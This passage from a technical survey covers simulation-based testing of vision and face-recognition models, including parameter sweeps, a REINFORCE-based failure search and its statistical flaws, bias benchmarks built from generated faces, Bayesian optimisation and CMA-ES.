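Comparing networks by the score $C$ can be misleading when their baseline accuracies are far apart. A network that recognises 90 objects at first and still recognises 63 of them after the change scores 0.70, while one that goes from 60 to 45 scores 0.75, even though the first is right more often both before and after. This is less of a concern here, since the largest ConvNext and Swin networks had similar top-5 accuracies at full object size (93.8% and 90.5%).

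*PUG* uses both kinds of design. For its animal collection, Bordes and colleagues rendered every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, which makes 215,040 images. The ImageNet-style collection covers more factors with only 88,328 images, because it varies one factor at a time. These are some of the accuracies on the second collection, in per cent:

| Network | ImageNet photographs | Size varied | Background varied | Light varied |
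|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |

ViT-Base, another transformer, is more accurate than Swin on photographs but less accurate on every rendered factor. These are raw accuracies, so some of Swin's lead may come from handling renders better in general. Across all the models, Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. Light was the hardest factor for all eleven models, none of which exceeded 19.1% accuracy on it. The models may share a weakness, or some renders may be too dark for anyone to recognise.

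### Sweeps of vision-language models

More recent studies apply the method to vision-language models. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) renders chess and poker scenes, varying the chosen factors in all combinations and holding the rest constant. One of its counting tests combines one to four objects with five levels of blur and renders five or ten images of each combination.

Two models were examined closely, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, both since superseded. GPT-4.1 counted up to five chess pieces very accurately. With larger numbers of objects, it slightly overcounted chess pieces but heavily undercounted poker cards, so a sweep over chess scenes alone would have given the wrong idea of its bias. When asked to locate a piece on a four-by-four board, Llama 4 Scout kept naming rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it assumed a standard board.

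In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) use a two-parameter sweep to test whether models confuse "higher in the image" with "further away". In most photographs, more distant things appear higher. This was true of 80.9% of the depth questions in one benchmark of real images and false of only 10.7%, so a model that uses this shortcut can still do well. The researchers therefore rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. They fixed the depths of two objects and moved each through 16 positions around the tunnel, giving a grid of 256 arrangements.

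Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.776 when the further object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. Moving only one object would have covered a single row of the grid, and whether raising that object lowers the probability of a correct answer depends on where the other one is. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B has the same problem. On the benchmark of real images, it scored 73.3% on questions that fit the shortcut and 41.7% on those that contradict it.

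*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests sixteen models, including GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3, on rendered objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The gap between people and models was widest in counting the blocks of each colour, where people got 93.3% of the objects completely right and the best model got 7.2%. To test whether the 3D view caused the errors, the researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B the same blocks as flat tiles, and its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow. Treating those two colours as one raised accuracy to 6.0% in 3D and 89.8% with flat tiles.

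The 3D presentation evidently matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show which aspect of it matters. As the paper acknowledges, the flat version simultaneously exposes every block, removes the need to combine two views and changes the layout. The tester partly decides what counts as one parameter. For example, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test of robot-control models, divides lighting into separate settings for colour, direction, highlights and shadows.

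### Varying everything and fitting a model

Instead of sweeping, a tester can vary all the parameters together and separate their effects afterwards. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, did this for 20 ImageNet classifiers with nine parameters covering camera, light and background. For each 3D object they rendered 5,000 images using Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts every parameter's range into equal slices and uses each slice once, in random combinations. They then fitted

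$$y=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\theta_j+\sum_j\beta_{jj}\theta_j^2+\sum_{j<k}\beta_{jk}\theta_j\theta_k,$$

where $y$ is the margin by which the correct class beats its strongest rival. The $\beta_{jk}$ terms capture the pairwise interactions that single sweeps miss.

Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors for every classifier, but such rankings depend on the range allowed for each parameter. The camera could move from 1 to 8 units away, which shrinks the object to roughly an eighth of its width. A narrower range would have made distance look less important. The results also complicate the earlier comparison between ConvNets and transformers. ConvNext's pattern of sensitivities was closer to the transformers' than to that of older ConvNets, so Galella and colleagues suggest that detailed design choices matter more than model family.

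These methods are good at showing which factors matter across the whole parameter space, but they are much less likely to find a failure confined to a small corner of it. Suppose a face model fails only when ten parameters are all in the top fifth of their ranges. The model would pass every test that starts from an average face and varies one or two parameters. A random sample would land in the failure region about once in ten million tries, so a regression on 5,000 samples would almost certainly have no failures to learn from. A search that changes many parameters together can reach such a region if the model's score gets gradually worse on the way there.

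## A learned search over simulated faces

*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz et al., CVPR 2022) presents a learned search over simulated faces. The search changes up to 62 parameters of a face at once and uses the tested model's scores to learn which way to change them.

### The faces and the networks

FLAME supplies the geometry of each head, including a movable jaw, neck and eyeballs, and the Basel texture model supplies the skin. Each model starts from an average and adds a weighted sum of standard variations, with the coefficients as the weights. For example, a coefficient of 2 on the first texture variation moves the skin colour two standard deviations from the average along that variation. PyTorch3D then renders the image.

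Each test uses a same-person pair like those in the running example, with one frontal render and one with the head turned. If their embeddings are $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Any similarity below the network's cutoff is a false non-match.

Ruiz and colleagues themselves trained the tested networks on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 491,000 photographs. The main network combines ResNet50, a standard convolutional design, with ArcFace, a training loss that increases the angle between different people's embeddings. It gets 99.1% of LFW pairs right, and its cutoff is 0.298. Newer networks have since overtaken these research networks, so the method is now more interesting than the particular weaknesses it found.

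### How the search learns

The search keeps a current guess, $\mu$, with one value for each parameter. It draws new settings from a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $\mu$, with a fixed variance of 0.05 for every parameter. This distribution is the search's policy, the reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution from which actions are drawn. On the yaw scale, where −1 and 1 are the two full profiles, the variance gives a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. The shape coefficients range from −2 to 2, so a typical draw changes each of them by only about 6% of its range.

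Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw $K$ lists of parameters, $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K$, from the policy.
2. Render a pair of images for each list.
3. Run the tested network on every pair and compute the losses, for example $1-s$.
4. If any loss exceeds the failure threshold $T$, stop and return that list.
5. Otherwise, move $\mu$ towards the draws that scored well and start again.

Step 5 uses REINFORCE, a 1992 rule for improving a policy by trial and error. If $R(\rho)$ is the reward for a draw, the aim is to raise the average reward $J(\mu)$. The rule estimates the gradient of $J$ as

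$$\nabla_\mu J\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R(\rho_k)-\beta\big)\,\nabla_\mu\log\pi_\mu(\rho_k),$$

where $\pi_\mu$ is the density of the bell curve and $\beta$ is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. With a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the last factor is simply $(\rho_k-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The update with step size $\eta$ is therefore

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\frac{\eta}{K\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R(\rho_k)-\beta\big)(\rho_k-\mu).$$

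Each update moves $\mu$ towards draws with rewards above the baseline and away from draws with rewards below it. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The formula contains no derivative of the renderer or of the tested network, so this is a black-box search.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose yaw is the only parameter and $\mu$ is 0.50, which corresponds to a head turned by 45 degrees. The policy draws 0.30 and 0.70, which give losses of 0.40 and 0.60, and the baseline is 0.50. If the reward is the loss, both draws push $\mu$ towards more yaw. The estimated gradient is 0.4, so a step size of 0.1 moves $\mu$ to 0.54, which turns the head closer to profile.

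However, the paper defines the reward as the *negative* loss, whereas a search for failures needs a reward that rises with the loss. Taken literally, the paper's definition reverses the example and moves $\mu$ to 0.46, towards pairs that are easier for the network. The reported searches did drive similarity down, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the program, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should change the sign.

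Each draw produces only one score, which the update uses to adjust every parameter. If a draw with a longer nose, paler skin and more yaw gets a high loss, the update moves $\mu$ towards all three changes, even if yaw alone caused the loss. The irrelevant changes tend to cancel out over many draws, but this requires many renders, especially with 62 parameters.

### A weakness planted in the training data

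Before searching, Ruiz and colleagues checked whether simulated faces can reveal a weakness that comes from real training photographs. They used DECA, a program that estimates 3D face parameters from a photograph, to measure the yaw of every training image. They then trained one network without the images whose yaw was below −0.5 and another without those above 0.5. Each exclusion removed about a tenth of the training data. They trained a third, normal network on all the images.

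Ruiz and colleagues tested the networks with a yaw sweep. For each of 25 simulated people, they compared a frontal render with renders across the whole yaw range, and they averaged the similarities into one curve per network. They measured the area between the normal network's curve and each of the other two. Only the ratios of these areas matter, because the units depend on the spacing of the points.

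| Network compared with the normal one | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without strongly negative yaw | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Trained without strongly positive yaw | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each network has its largest deficit on the side missing from its training data. On the negative side, the areas are 8.69 for the network trained without those images and 2.71 for the other. On the positive side, they are 4.68 for the first network and 8.46 for the second. This contrast is smaller because the first network is also somewhat weak on the positive side. Its average similarity is 0.18 below the normal network's at full negative profile and 0.10 below at full positive profile. The second network's deficit at full negative profile is only 0.01.

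Ruiz and colleagues attribute the normal network's general advantage to its larger training set. That can't fully explain the spillover, because the two weakened networks had lost similar amounts of data. A tester who saw only the first network's curve would correctly conclude that it was weak on profiles, but might look for the missing photographs on both sides.

This is good evidence that the renders are realistic enough to expose a gap in real training data, at least for yaw. The experiment did not use the learned search, so it provides no evidence about how well that search works. The tester already knew which parameter to vary, and sweeping that one parameter was enough. The curves also show lower average similarity, not the number of rejected pairs.

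The paper also does not report a matching test on real profile photographs. A network that has never seen a strong left turn in training will very likely do worse on photographs of one, but real images would be needed to measure how much worse and to check whether the spillover appears there too. Ruiz and colleagues state that, in general, transfer would require matched simulated and real cases to have similar losses in most cases. The sweep relies on this condition for yaw without testing it.

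### What the searches found

The first search varied 15 shape and 15 texture coefficients, and the second image in each pair was always a profile. On 100 random identities, the main network scored 99%, which Ruiz and colleagues describe as very close to its 99.1% on LFW. The match is not very meaningful, because one failure in 100 pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to almost 100%. LFW also includes pairs of different people and has few profiles, so the two figures measure different abilities.

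Under the learned search, "accuracy" dropped to 36%. The average similarity fell from 0.518 on the random pairs to 0.263, which is below the cutoff.

The second set of searches used 30 shape coefficients, 30 texture coefficients, yaw and pitch. Ruiz and colleagues ran them on four networks, all of which score between 98.85% and 99.1% on LFW. CosFace is an alternative to the ArcFace loss, and MobileNet is a small network meant for phones. These are the accuracies in per cent:

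| Network | Uniform draws | Bell-curve draws | Random optimisation | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet50 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93 | 49 |
| CosFace, ResNet50 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 86 | 57 |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet50 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 73 | 34 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100 | 99.8 | 96 | 58 |

The first two columns score single draws, 1,000 per cell. The last two score whole runs, 100 per cell, and count the share that ended without a failure. Going from 99.9% to 49% therefore combines two changes, a cleverer choice of inputs and many more chances to fail. If uniform sampling also had 200 tries per run, its 99.9% would become about 82%, because

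$$0.999^{200}\approx 0.82.$$

Uniform draws were easier in this larger space than in the first experiment, with an average similarity of 0.766 instead of 0.518. This is probably because yaw now varied, so half of the draws turned the head by less than 45 degrees. The learned search also succeeded less often, in 51 of 100 runs instead of 64.

For MobileNet, a thousand uniform draws produced no failures, but 42 of the 100 search runs found one. Someone with only the LFW score and the random test would have had no failure to examine.

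The comparison with random optimisation is the most informative about the learning rule, because both methods work in runs. Random optimisation normally makes random changes to the best setting so far and keeps those that help. Random optimisation found failures in 4 to 27 runs out of 100, and the learned search found them in 42 to 66. These differences are large and consistent if both methods had the same budget, but the paper gives the 200-iteration cap only for the learned search.

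Ranking the four networks is harder. With 100 runs each, figures near 50% are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 34% and 58% reflect a real difference, but 49% and 57% may not. The networks also have different cutoffs, from 0.237 for CosFace to 0.298, and a lower cutoff makes it harder for a search to succeed.

The paper says that the search brought the average similarity below the cutoff, but its table shows this for only one of the four networks. MobileNet's average was 0.372, above its cutoff of 0.294. Nearly three fifths of its runs failed to find anything, which presumably kept the average up.

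### Testing the efficiency claim

Ruiz and colleagues claim that the search is 400% more sample-efficient than random sampling. The claim rests on the search's failures per iteration on the main network, divided by those of uniform sampling:

$$\frac{51/12{,}587}{1/1{,}000}\approx 4.05.$$

Four times as efficient would be 300% more efficient, not 400%. The denominator is based on a single failure, so an exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 163.

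The paper also gives no value for $K$, the number of pairs tested per iteration. If $K$ were 5, the search would have tested about 63,000 pairs, and its failure rate per pair would be slightly below that of uniform sampling.

The learned search compares less well with the bell-curve draws, which produced 7 failures in 1,000 (0.7%) on the same network, against the search's 0.4% per iteration. If runs of 200 such draws replaced the learned search, the expected "accuracies" for the four networks, in table order, would be about 25%, 45%, 1% and 67%, compared with 49%, 57%, 34% and 58% for the learned search. On these estimates, random sampling from the wide bell curve would find failures in more runs than the learned search on three of the four networks.

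The estimates for the individual networks are rough because each rests on between 2 and 23 failures. The bell curve was also very wide, with a standard deviation equal to half the permitted range. About a third of the draws for each parameter would land outside the limits, and the paper doesn't say whether the program moved them back to the edge or left them outside. In either case, roughly 20 of the 62 parameters in a typical draw would be at or beyond their limits, so the simple method may have done well because it produced stranger heads.

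The results show that the learned search has a higher success rate per run than uniform sampling and that it beats one kind of local random search. They don't establish that it is more efficient than well-chosen random sampling. To test that, a tester would repeat the comparison with the same permitted ranges and number of renders for each method, and with enough draws for random sampling to find a few dozen failures.

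In the published totals, the 49 unsuccessful runs took 9,800 of the 12,587 iterations, so the 51 successful runs averaged only about 55 each. Stopping each run earlier and restarting somewhere else might find more failures in the same number of iterations.

### Mapping a failure region

A successful run returns one face that the model gets wrong. To find how far the failure extends, Ruiz and colleagues use a version of flood fill, the method paint programs use to fill an enclosed area with colour.

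1. Lay a grid over the parameter space around the failing point.
2. Put the point's neighbours on a waiting list. With $n$ parameters there are $2n$ of them, one step up and one step down in each parameter.
3. Take a point off the list, render it and test it.
4. If it fails, add it to the region and put its unvisited neighbours on the list. If it passes, go no further in that direction.
5. Continue until the list is empty.

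Ruiz and colleagues demonstrated this with two parameters, the first shape and first texture coefficients. Each pair consisted of a frontal face with a neutral expression and a profile with an open jaw. They also tested a full grid over both parameters, so they could plot the similarity as a surface with the cutoff as a flat plane through it.

Only the ArcFace ResNet50 network had a failure region. The other networks' landscapes stayed above the cutoff everywhere, and MobileNet's was far above it. Ruiz and colleagues call the variety surprising because all the networks were trained on the same data, and they say they have no verified explanation.

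This shows that one network's failures form a connected area. It shows much less about the other networks, because the landscape varies only two of the 62 parameters. MobileNet had no failures in the landscape, but when all 62 could change, 42 of its 100 search runs found failures.

The method quickly becomes too expensive with more parameters. It has to render every failing grid point and also the passing points just outside, since it can't recognise the boundary without testing them. For a box-shaped region $k$ steps wide in each of $n$ parameters, that takes

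$$k^n+2n\,k^{n-1}$$

renders. A region 10 steps wide needs 140 renders with two parameters, 18,000 with four and 2.2 million with six. With 62 parameters, mapping even a region two steps wide is out of the question.

Stopping the published version early doesn't help much. Its waiting list is a stack, so it always takes the newest point first and tends to follow a long path away from the starting point, leaving the near neighbours for later. Taking the oldest point first would explore outwards evenly, which is better for a tester with a limited budget. Another option is to vary only the two or three parameters that seem to matter and keep the rest at their failing values.

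The result also depends on the grid spacing. On a coarse grid, flood fill can jump across a narrow strip of correct answers and merge two regions, or miss a thin connection and return only part of a region. Flood fill also never finds a region separate from the one it started in.

### Edges, exaggerated heads and biased face models

In their supplementary material, Ruiz and colleagues report that most unsuccessful searches got stuck at the edges of the permitted parameter ranges. The faces there were hard for the network, but not hard enough to make it fail, and the search had difficulty moving away. Ruiz and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with more parameters. The policy here keeps only its current mean, whereas a search that models all its earlier results, like the Bayesian searches researchers have used to look for bias in face detectors, can jump to a part of the space it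 hasn't tried.

The failures it did find share some features. Ruiz and colleagues list long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, and differences between the left and right sides of the face. They also plotted the failures along the first four shape coefficients, and found them at many different values of the first two but rarely where the third and fourth were near average. The third coefficient adds a bulge to the head and the fourth tucks the jaw, and both changes are much easier to see in profile. It makes sense that a network would be worse at matching two pictures when the second shows features that the first hides.

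People might also struggle to tell that the two images show the same head. The label is correct by construction, but the paper reports no test with human viewers. If they couldn't tell either, the failure would be better evidence of the limits of a single frontal picture than of a flaw in the network.

The permitted ranges also allow some very unusual heads. This kind of face model usually assumes that the coefficients of real heads are independent and follow a standard bell curve. If so, the sum of the 30 squared shape coefficients measures how unusual a head is. The average sum is 30, and only one person in 20 exceeds about 44. A simulated head with half its coefficients at the limit of 2 and the other half at an ordinary value of 1 has a sum of 75, which roughly one person in 100,000 would reach. A tester could rule out such heads by also capping the sum at 44. The number of failures that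 remained under the cap would be a better guide to ordinary use than the published figures.

The face model can also cover too narrow a range of faces. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) tested methods that estimate facial skin colour from images and found them biased towards light skin, partly because of their assumptions about which colours are likely. A texture model can have the same problem if most of the people whose faces were used to build it have light skin. Dark skin then falls near or beyond the edge of the model's range, and a search may report ordinary dark skin as an extreme texture.

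Ruiz and colleagues also consider it a major limitation that all the failures are simulated. They argue that yaw is unusually easy to link to reality because software can measure it in photographs. Finding a real person who matches all 60 shape and texture coefficients of a failing face would require an extremely large collection of faces.

### Later tests with generated faces

Several later studies replace the 3D face model with neural image generators, whose faces look more like photographs. These generators give a weaker guarantee that identity stays fixed, because rotating or aging a face may also change whose face it is. The tester therefore needs another way to establish that the label is still correct.

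In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had people judge whether pairs of generated faces showed the same person. They started from 100 faces and made six versions of each, covering two genders and three racial groups. They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time, which gave 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people. Nine people judged each pair, and their consensus replaced the intended label.

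The three recognition models tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones. Liang and colleagues found no statistical differences between the groups in how similar people judged the pairs to be, which is evidence against the gap arising because the generator preserved identity less well for Black and East Asian faces. The pairs of different people also let them measure false matches. The heads turn by at most 30 degrees, so the study doesn't cover profiles.

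*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) tests a wider range of changes on six systems, including the commercial services AWS Rekognition and Face++. Its 11,821 image pairs cover 20 changes, such as adding sunglasses or a beard, in eight demographic groups. An image generator makes a face, an editing program changes one attribute, and automated checkers reject edits that failed, left visible flaws or changed something else. The researchers did not use face-recognition models as checkers, because such a model would have removed the pairs that were difficult for it.

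They set each system's cutoff to allow one false match in 1,000. Here are the lowest and highest false non-match rates across the groups for three of the systems, in per cent. FaceNet dates from 2015 and AdaFace from 2022.

| Change | AWS Rekognition | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head band | 0 | 0–2.7 | 0–5.3 |
| Thick beard (men only) | 0–24.0 | 1.3–32.4 | 21.3–48.0 |
| Sunglasses | 0–29.3 | 1.4–48.0 | 18.7–76.0 |
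| Face mask | 0–18.7 | 4.1–52.8 | 30.7–80.0 |

The breakdown is useful because an average over all faces would hide differences between groups. Sunglasses caused AWS to reject 24% of pairs of East Asian men and 29.3% of pairs of East Asian women, but no more than 4% in any other group. The rate for beards was also highest for East Asian men, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few bearded men from that group.

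Each rate is imprecise because it comes from at most 75 pairs. By the rule of three, a rate of 0% means only that the true rate is probably below 4%. Some pairs may also be mislabelled. For 95% of the 1,583 pairs in a survey, most respondents thought that the person's identity was preserved, so mislabelled pairs alone could produce a false non-match rate of a few per cent. Rates of 20% and more are much harder to explain that way.

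For the edits, a majority of survey respondents agreed with the automated checkers on only 63% of the pairs the checkers had accepted. The paper's higher figure of 84% counts pairs for which at least one respondent agreed. The disagreement matters because unintended changes inflate the failure rates. When Ramesh and colleagues kept pairs in which other attributes had also changed, false non-match rates rose for most combinations of attribute and group. They also set the cutoffs using generated faces, so a system's false-match rate on real photographs may differ from one in 1,000.

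*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025), another study with controlled edits, needs more caution. It varies pose, lighting and expression across five demographic groups and attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting. The paper reports that the gap between the best and worst groups' acceptance rates is 6.3 points for ArcFace and 2.5 for AdaFace, but its own results table gives 4.4 and 1.3. AdaFace has the smaller gap either way, though the mismatch makes a precise share such as 42% hard to rely on.

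Generated faces can also be so unlike real ones that testing on them ranks models wrongly. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones. It compared the datasets using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two datasets put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Two synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones, averaged over several error measures, which was close to the correlation among the real datasets.

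The two synthetic datasets designed for evaluation did worst, at 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k. ControlFace10k has a frontal view and two profiles of each invented person, much like the pairs in Ruiz and colleagues' search. Its main problem was that the models rated different people as too similar. MorphFace and Vec2Face tracked the real rankings more closely than CemiFace did, although CemiFace's images were statistically closer to real photographs.

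That finding suggests that any search over simulated faces should also render a few thousand pairs of different invented people and check whether the network scores them as too similar, which would take little extra work. Ruiz and colleagues applied one cutoff per network to renders of the same person and didn't report similarities for renders of different people. If the renders' shared look inflates a network's similarity scores for all simulated faces, including same-person pairs, the search misses failures that it would find in more varied images.

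None of these four studies searches for failures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues score models on existing datasets, and the other three studies apply a fixed list of changes to generated faces. Both designs make results easy to compare across systems. But CounterFace, for instance, adds sunglasses or a beard and never both, so it would miss a system that fails only on the combination. *Exploring the Lands Between* (2024) does search a generator's latent space for faces on which recognition models and human raters disagree. It takes a small step in a random direction from a starting face and assumes that the person stays the same. Choosing directions at random avoids guessing in advance which factors matter, but someone still has to work out what changed, as with any latent vector that has no label.

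## Bayesian, evolutionary and genetic searches

Ruiz and colleagues' learned search uses each score once, to move the centre of a bell curve, and then discards it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every score and uses them to predict where the next failure might be. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, also moves a bell curve, but changes the curve's shape as it searches. A genetic search keeps a population of scenes and recombines them. These three alternatives are black-box searches, so they also work on commercial services.

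### Bayesian optimisation

The method suits simulations that are slow or expensive to run. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) sets out the usual loop:

1. Simulate a few seed settings and record their losses.
2. Fit a surrogate that predicts the loss at untested settings.
3. Choose the next setting with an acquisition rule, which scores every candidate using the surrogate.
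4. Simulate that setting, add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.
5. When the budget runs out, return the setting with the highest loss.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a standard deviation. It relies on a kernel, a function that sets how closely the losses at two settings should agree. A common kernel is

$$k(\rho,\rho')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\rho-\rho'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

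which is 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for settings much further apart than $\ell$. Suppose the tester has measured losses $y$ without noise and rescaled them to have mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted loss $m$ and its variance $s^2$ at a new setting are

$$m(\rho)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(\rho)=1-\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between tested settings and $\mathbf{k}$ those between the new setting and each tested one. Near a tested setting, the prediction follows the measured loss and the uncertainty almost vanishes. Far from all of them, the prediction returns to the average and the uncertainty is at its largest.

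Two acquisition rules are common. The upper confidence bound is $m(\rho)+\kappa s(\rho)$, where a larger $\kappa$ favours uncertain settings. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new loss would exceed the highest so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

Suppose the highest loss so far is 0.58. For a setting near the one that produced it, the surrogate predicts a loss of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a dim setting in an unexplored region, it predicts 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With $\kappa=2$, the upper confidence bounds are 0.64 and 0.80, so the search tries the dim setting. With $\kappa=0.5$, they are 0.61 and 0.575, so it tries the nearby setting. Expected improvement is 0.022 for the nearby setting and 0.028 for the dim one, so a search using that rule tries the dim setting.

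Bayesian optimisation works best with a handful of continuous parameters and a loss that changes smoothly. Categories such as hairstyle need a special kernel, because there is no obvious distance between a ponytail and a fringe. With many parameters, most settings are far from every test, and predictions there are little better than guessing the average loss. The running time of the standard calculation also grows with the cube of the number of tests. *AutoODD* (2025) describes some extensions, including searches confined to a few directions and an acquisition rule that penalises candidates similar to earlier ones.

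### Looking for faces that detectors miss

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) used Bayesian optimisation to look for faces that commercial detectors miss. The researchers put a simulated head in a room with several light sources and varied six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Skin type | lightest to darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale |
| Skin age | unwrinkled to heavily wrinkled |
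| Head pitch | −85 to 85 degrees |
| Head yaw | −145 to 145 degrees |
| Mouth | closed to fully open |
| Eyes | open to closed |

They sent the images to face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. The loss was 1 if the detector missed the face and 0 otherwise, and they chose each new image by expected improvement. After 800 samples, the search had found 724 failures and random sampling had found 503, apparently totaled across all four services. The improvement was over 500% for IBM's detector, which missed the fewest faces.

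The missed faces tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, older-looking skin. This skew was smallest for IBM's detector, probably because the company had improved it after an earlier study found bias. The researchers note that the results agree with earlier tests on photographs.

The yaw range makes the failure counts less reliable. Under uniform sampling, about 38% of heads would be turned beyond full profile, and at 145 degrees the image shows mostly the back of the head. A detector that reports no face there is arguably right, but the study counts this as a failure. Some of the extra failures found by the search may therefore be heads facing away. This problem affects the skin-type finding less in the random samples, because skin type and yaw are independent there.

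The pass-or-fail loss also limits what the surrogate can learn, since a face that the detector almost missed scores 0, the same as an easy one. A miss scores 1, so no later loss can be higher than the first miss. Expected improvement still ranks the candidates after that, but only because the Gaussian process puts no upper limit on the loss and so gives some probability to values above 1.

In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), one surrogate-guided search did about as well as random sampling on a robot-grasping task. The researchers attribute this to the pass-or-fail score, which made the search depend heavily on the failures in its starting data. A tester can avoid the problem by using a graded output, such as a detector's confidence, if the service provides one.

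### The adversarial examiner

Shu and colleagues' "adversarial examiner" uses a graded score, the probability that an object classifier assigns to the correct class. The examiner chooses each new view of an object based on the results for earlier views.

The objects come from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, of which the study used 51,190 in 55 classes. Shu and colleagues trained two networks on ten renders per object. For each class, they then took the validation object with the highest probability for the correct class and searched for bad views of it. The search could change nine parameters:

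- the brightness of the sun and of a lamp
- the lamp's distance and its two direction angles
- the camera's distance, its two direction angles and its rotation.

One version of the examiner used Bayesian optimisation with an upper confidence bound. The other used reinforcement learning, with a small network that picked the nine values one after another from 100 levels each. It learned by policy gradient, like the learned face search. These are the average probabilities given to the correct class, in per cent:

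| Tested network | Search | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | Bayesian | 60.1 | 43.6 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 68.6 | 38.9 | 13.1 |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian | 64.2 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 45.6 |

Bayesian optimisation was ahead after 100 steps, and reinforcement learning was ahead after 300. But reinforcement learning used batches of 32, so if each step was one batch, its 500 steps required 16,000 renders, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimisation.

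The published algorithm also averages the losses at the last step instead of the highest losses found. This favours reinforcement learning, which settles on a weakness. A search that uses an upper confidence bound keeps trying uncertain settings, so it may well end on an easy view. Reporting the worst view found within a fixed number of renders would be fairer.

The study has no random-search baseline either. Step 0 is an ordinary average, and the worst of 500 random views would also score far below 60%. The results show that both searches find bad views, but not that they find them faster than random sampling would.

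The bad views make sense, since barrels and bowls both look round from below and were easy to confuse there, while aeroplanes have distinctive features from every angle. Networks trained on fewer renders per object also did worse. After 200 Bayesian steps, the average probability was 49.8% for a network trained on ten renders per object and 10.9% for one trained on a single render.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. The covariance matrix $C$ describes the shape of the bell curve, that is, how widely each parameter varies and which parameters tend to change together. Each round goes as follows:

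1. Draw a batch of settings from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$.
2. Render them and rank them by loss.
3. Move $\mu$ to a weighted average of the best settings, meaning those with the highest loss.
4. Stretch the bell curve in the directions where the best settings lay, and shrink it in the others.

In simplified form, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and a learning rate $c$, the updates are

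$$\mu'=\sum_i w_i\,\rho_{(i)},\qquad C'=(1-c)\,C+c\sum_i w_i\,(\rho_{(i)}-\mu)(\rho_{(i)}-\mu)^{\top},$$

where $\rho_{(i)}$ is the setting ranked $i$-th. The full algorithm also adjusts the overall step size.

Suppose there are two parameters, yaw and lamp brightness, on comparable scales. The search starts at $(0,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two best settings are $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-2)$, both more turned and dimmer. With equal weights and $c=0.2$, the mean moves to $(1.5,-1.5)$ and the covariance becomes

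$$C'=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&-0.5\\-0.5&1.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviation grows to 1.34 along the line where yaw rises as brightness falls, and shrinks to 0.89 at right angles to it. The next batch will therefore contain more turned heads in dim light. Ruiz and colleagues' search has a fixed variance, so it would move its mean but keep spreading its draws equally in all directions.

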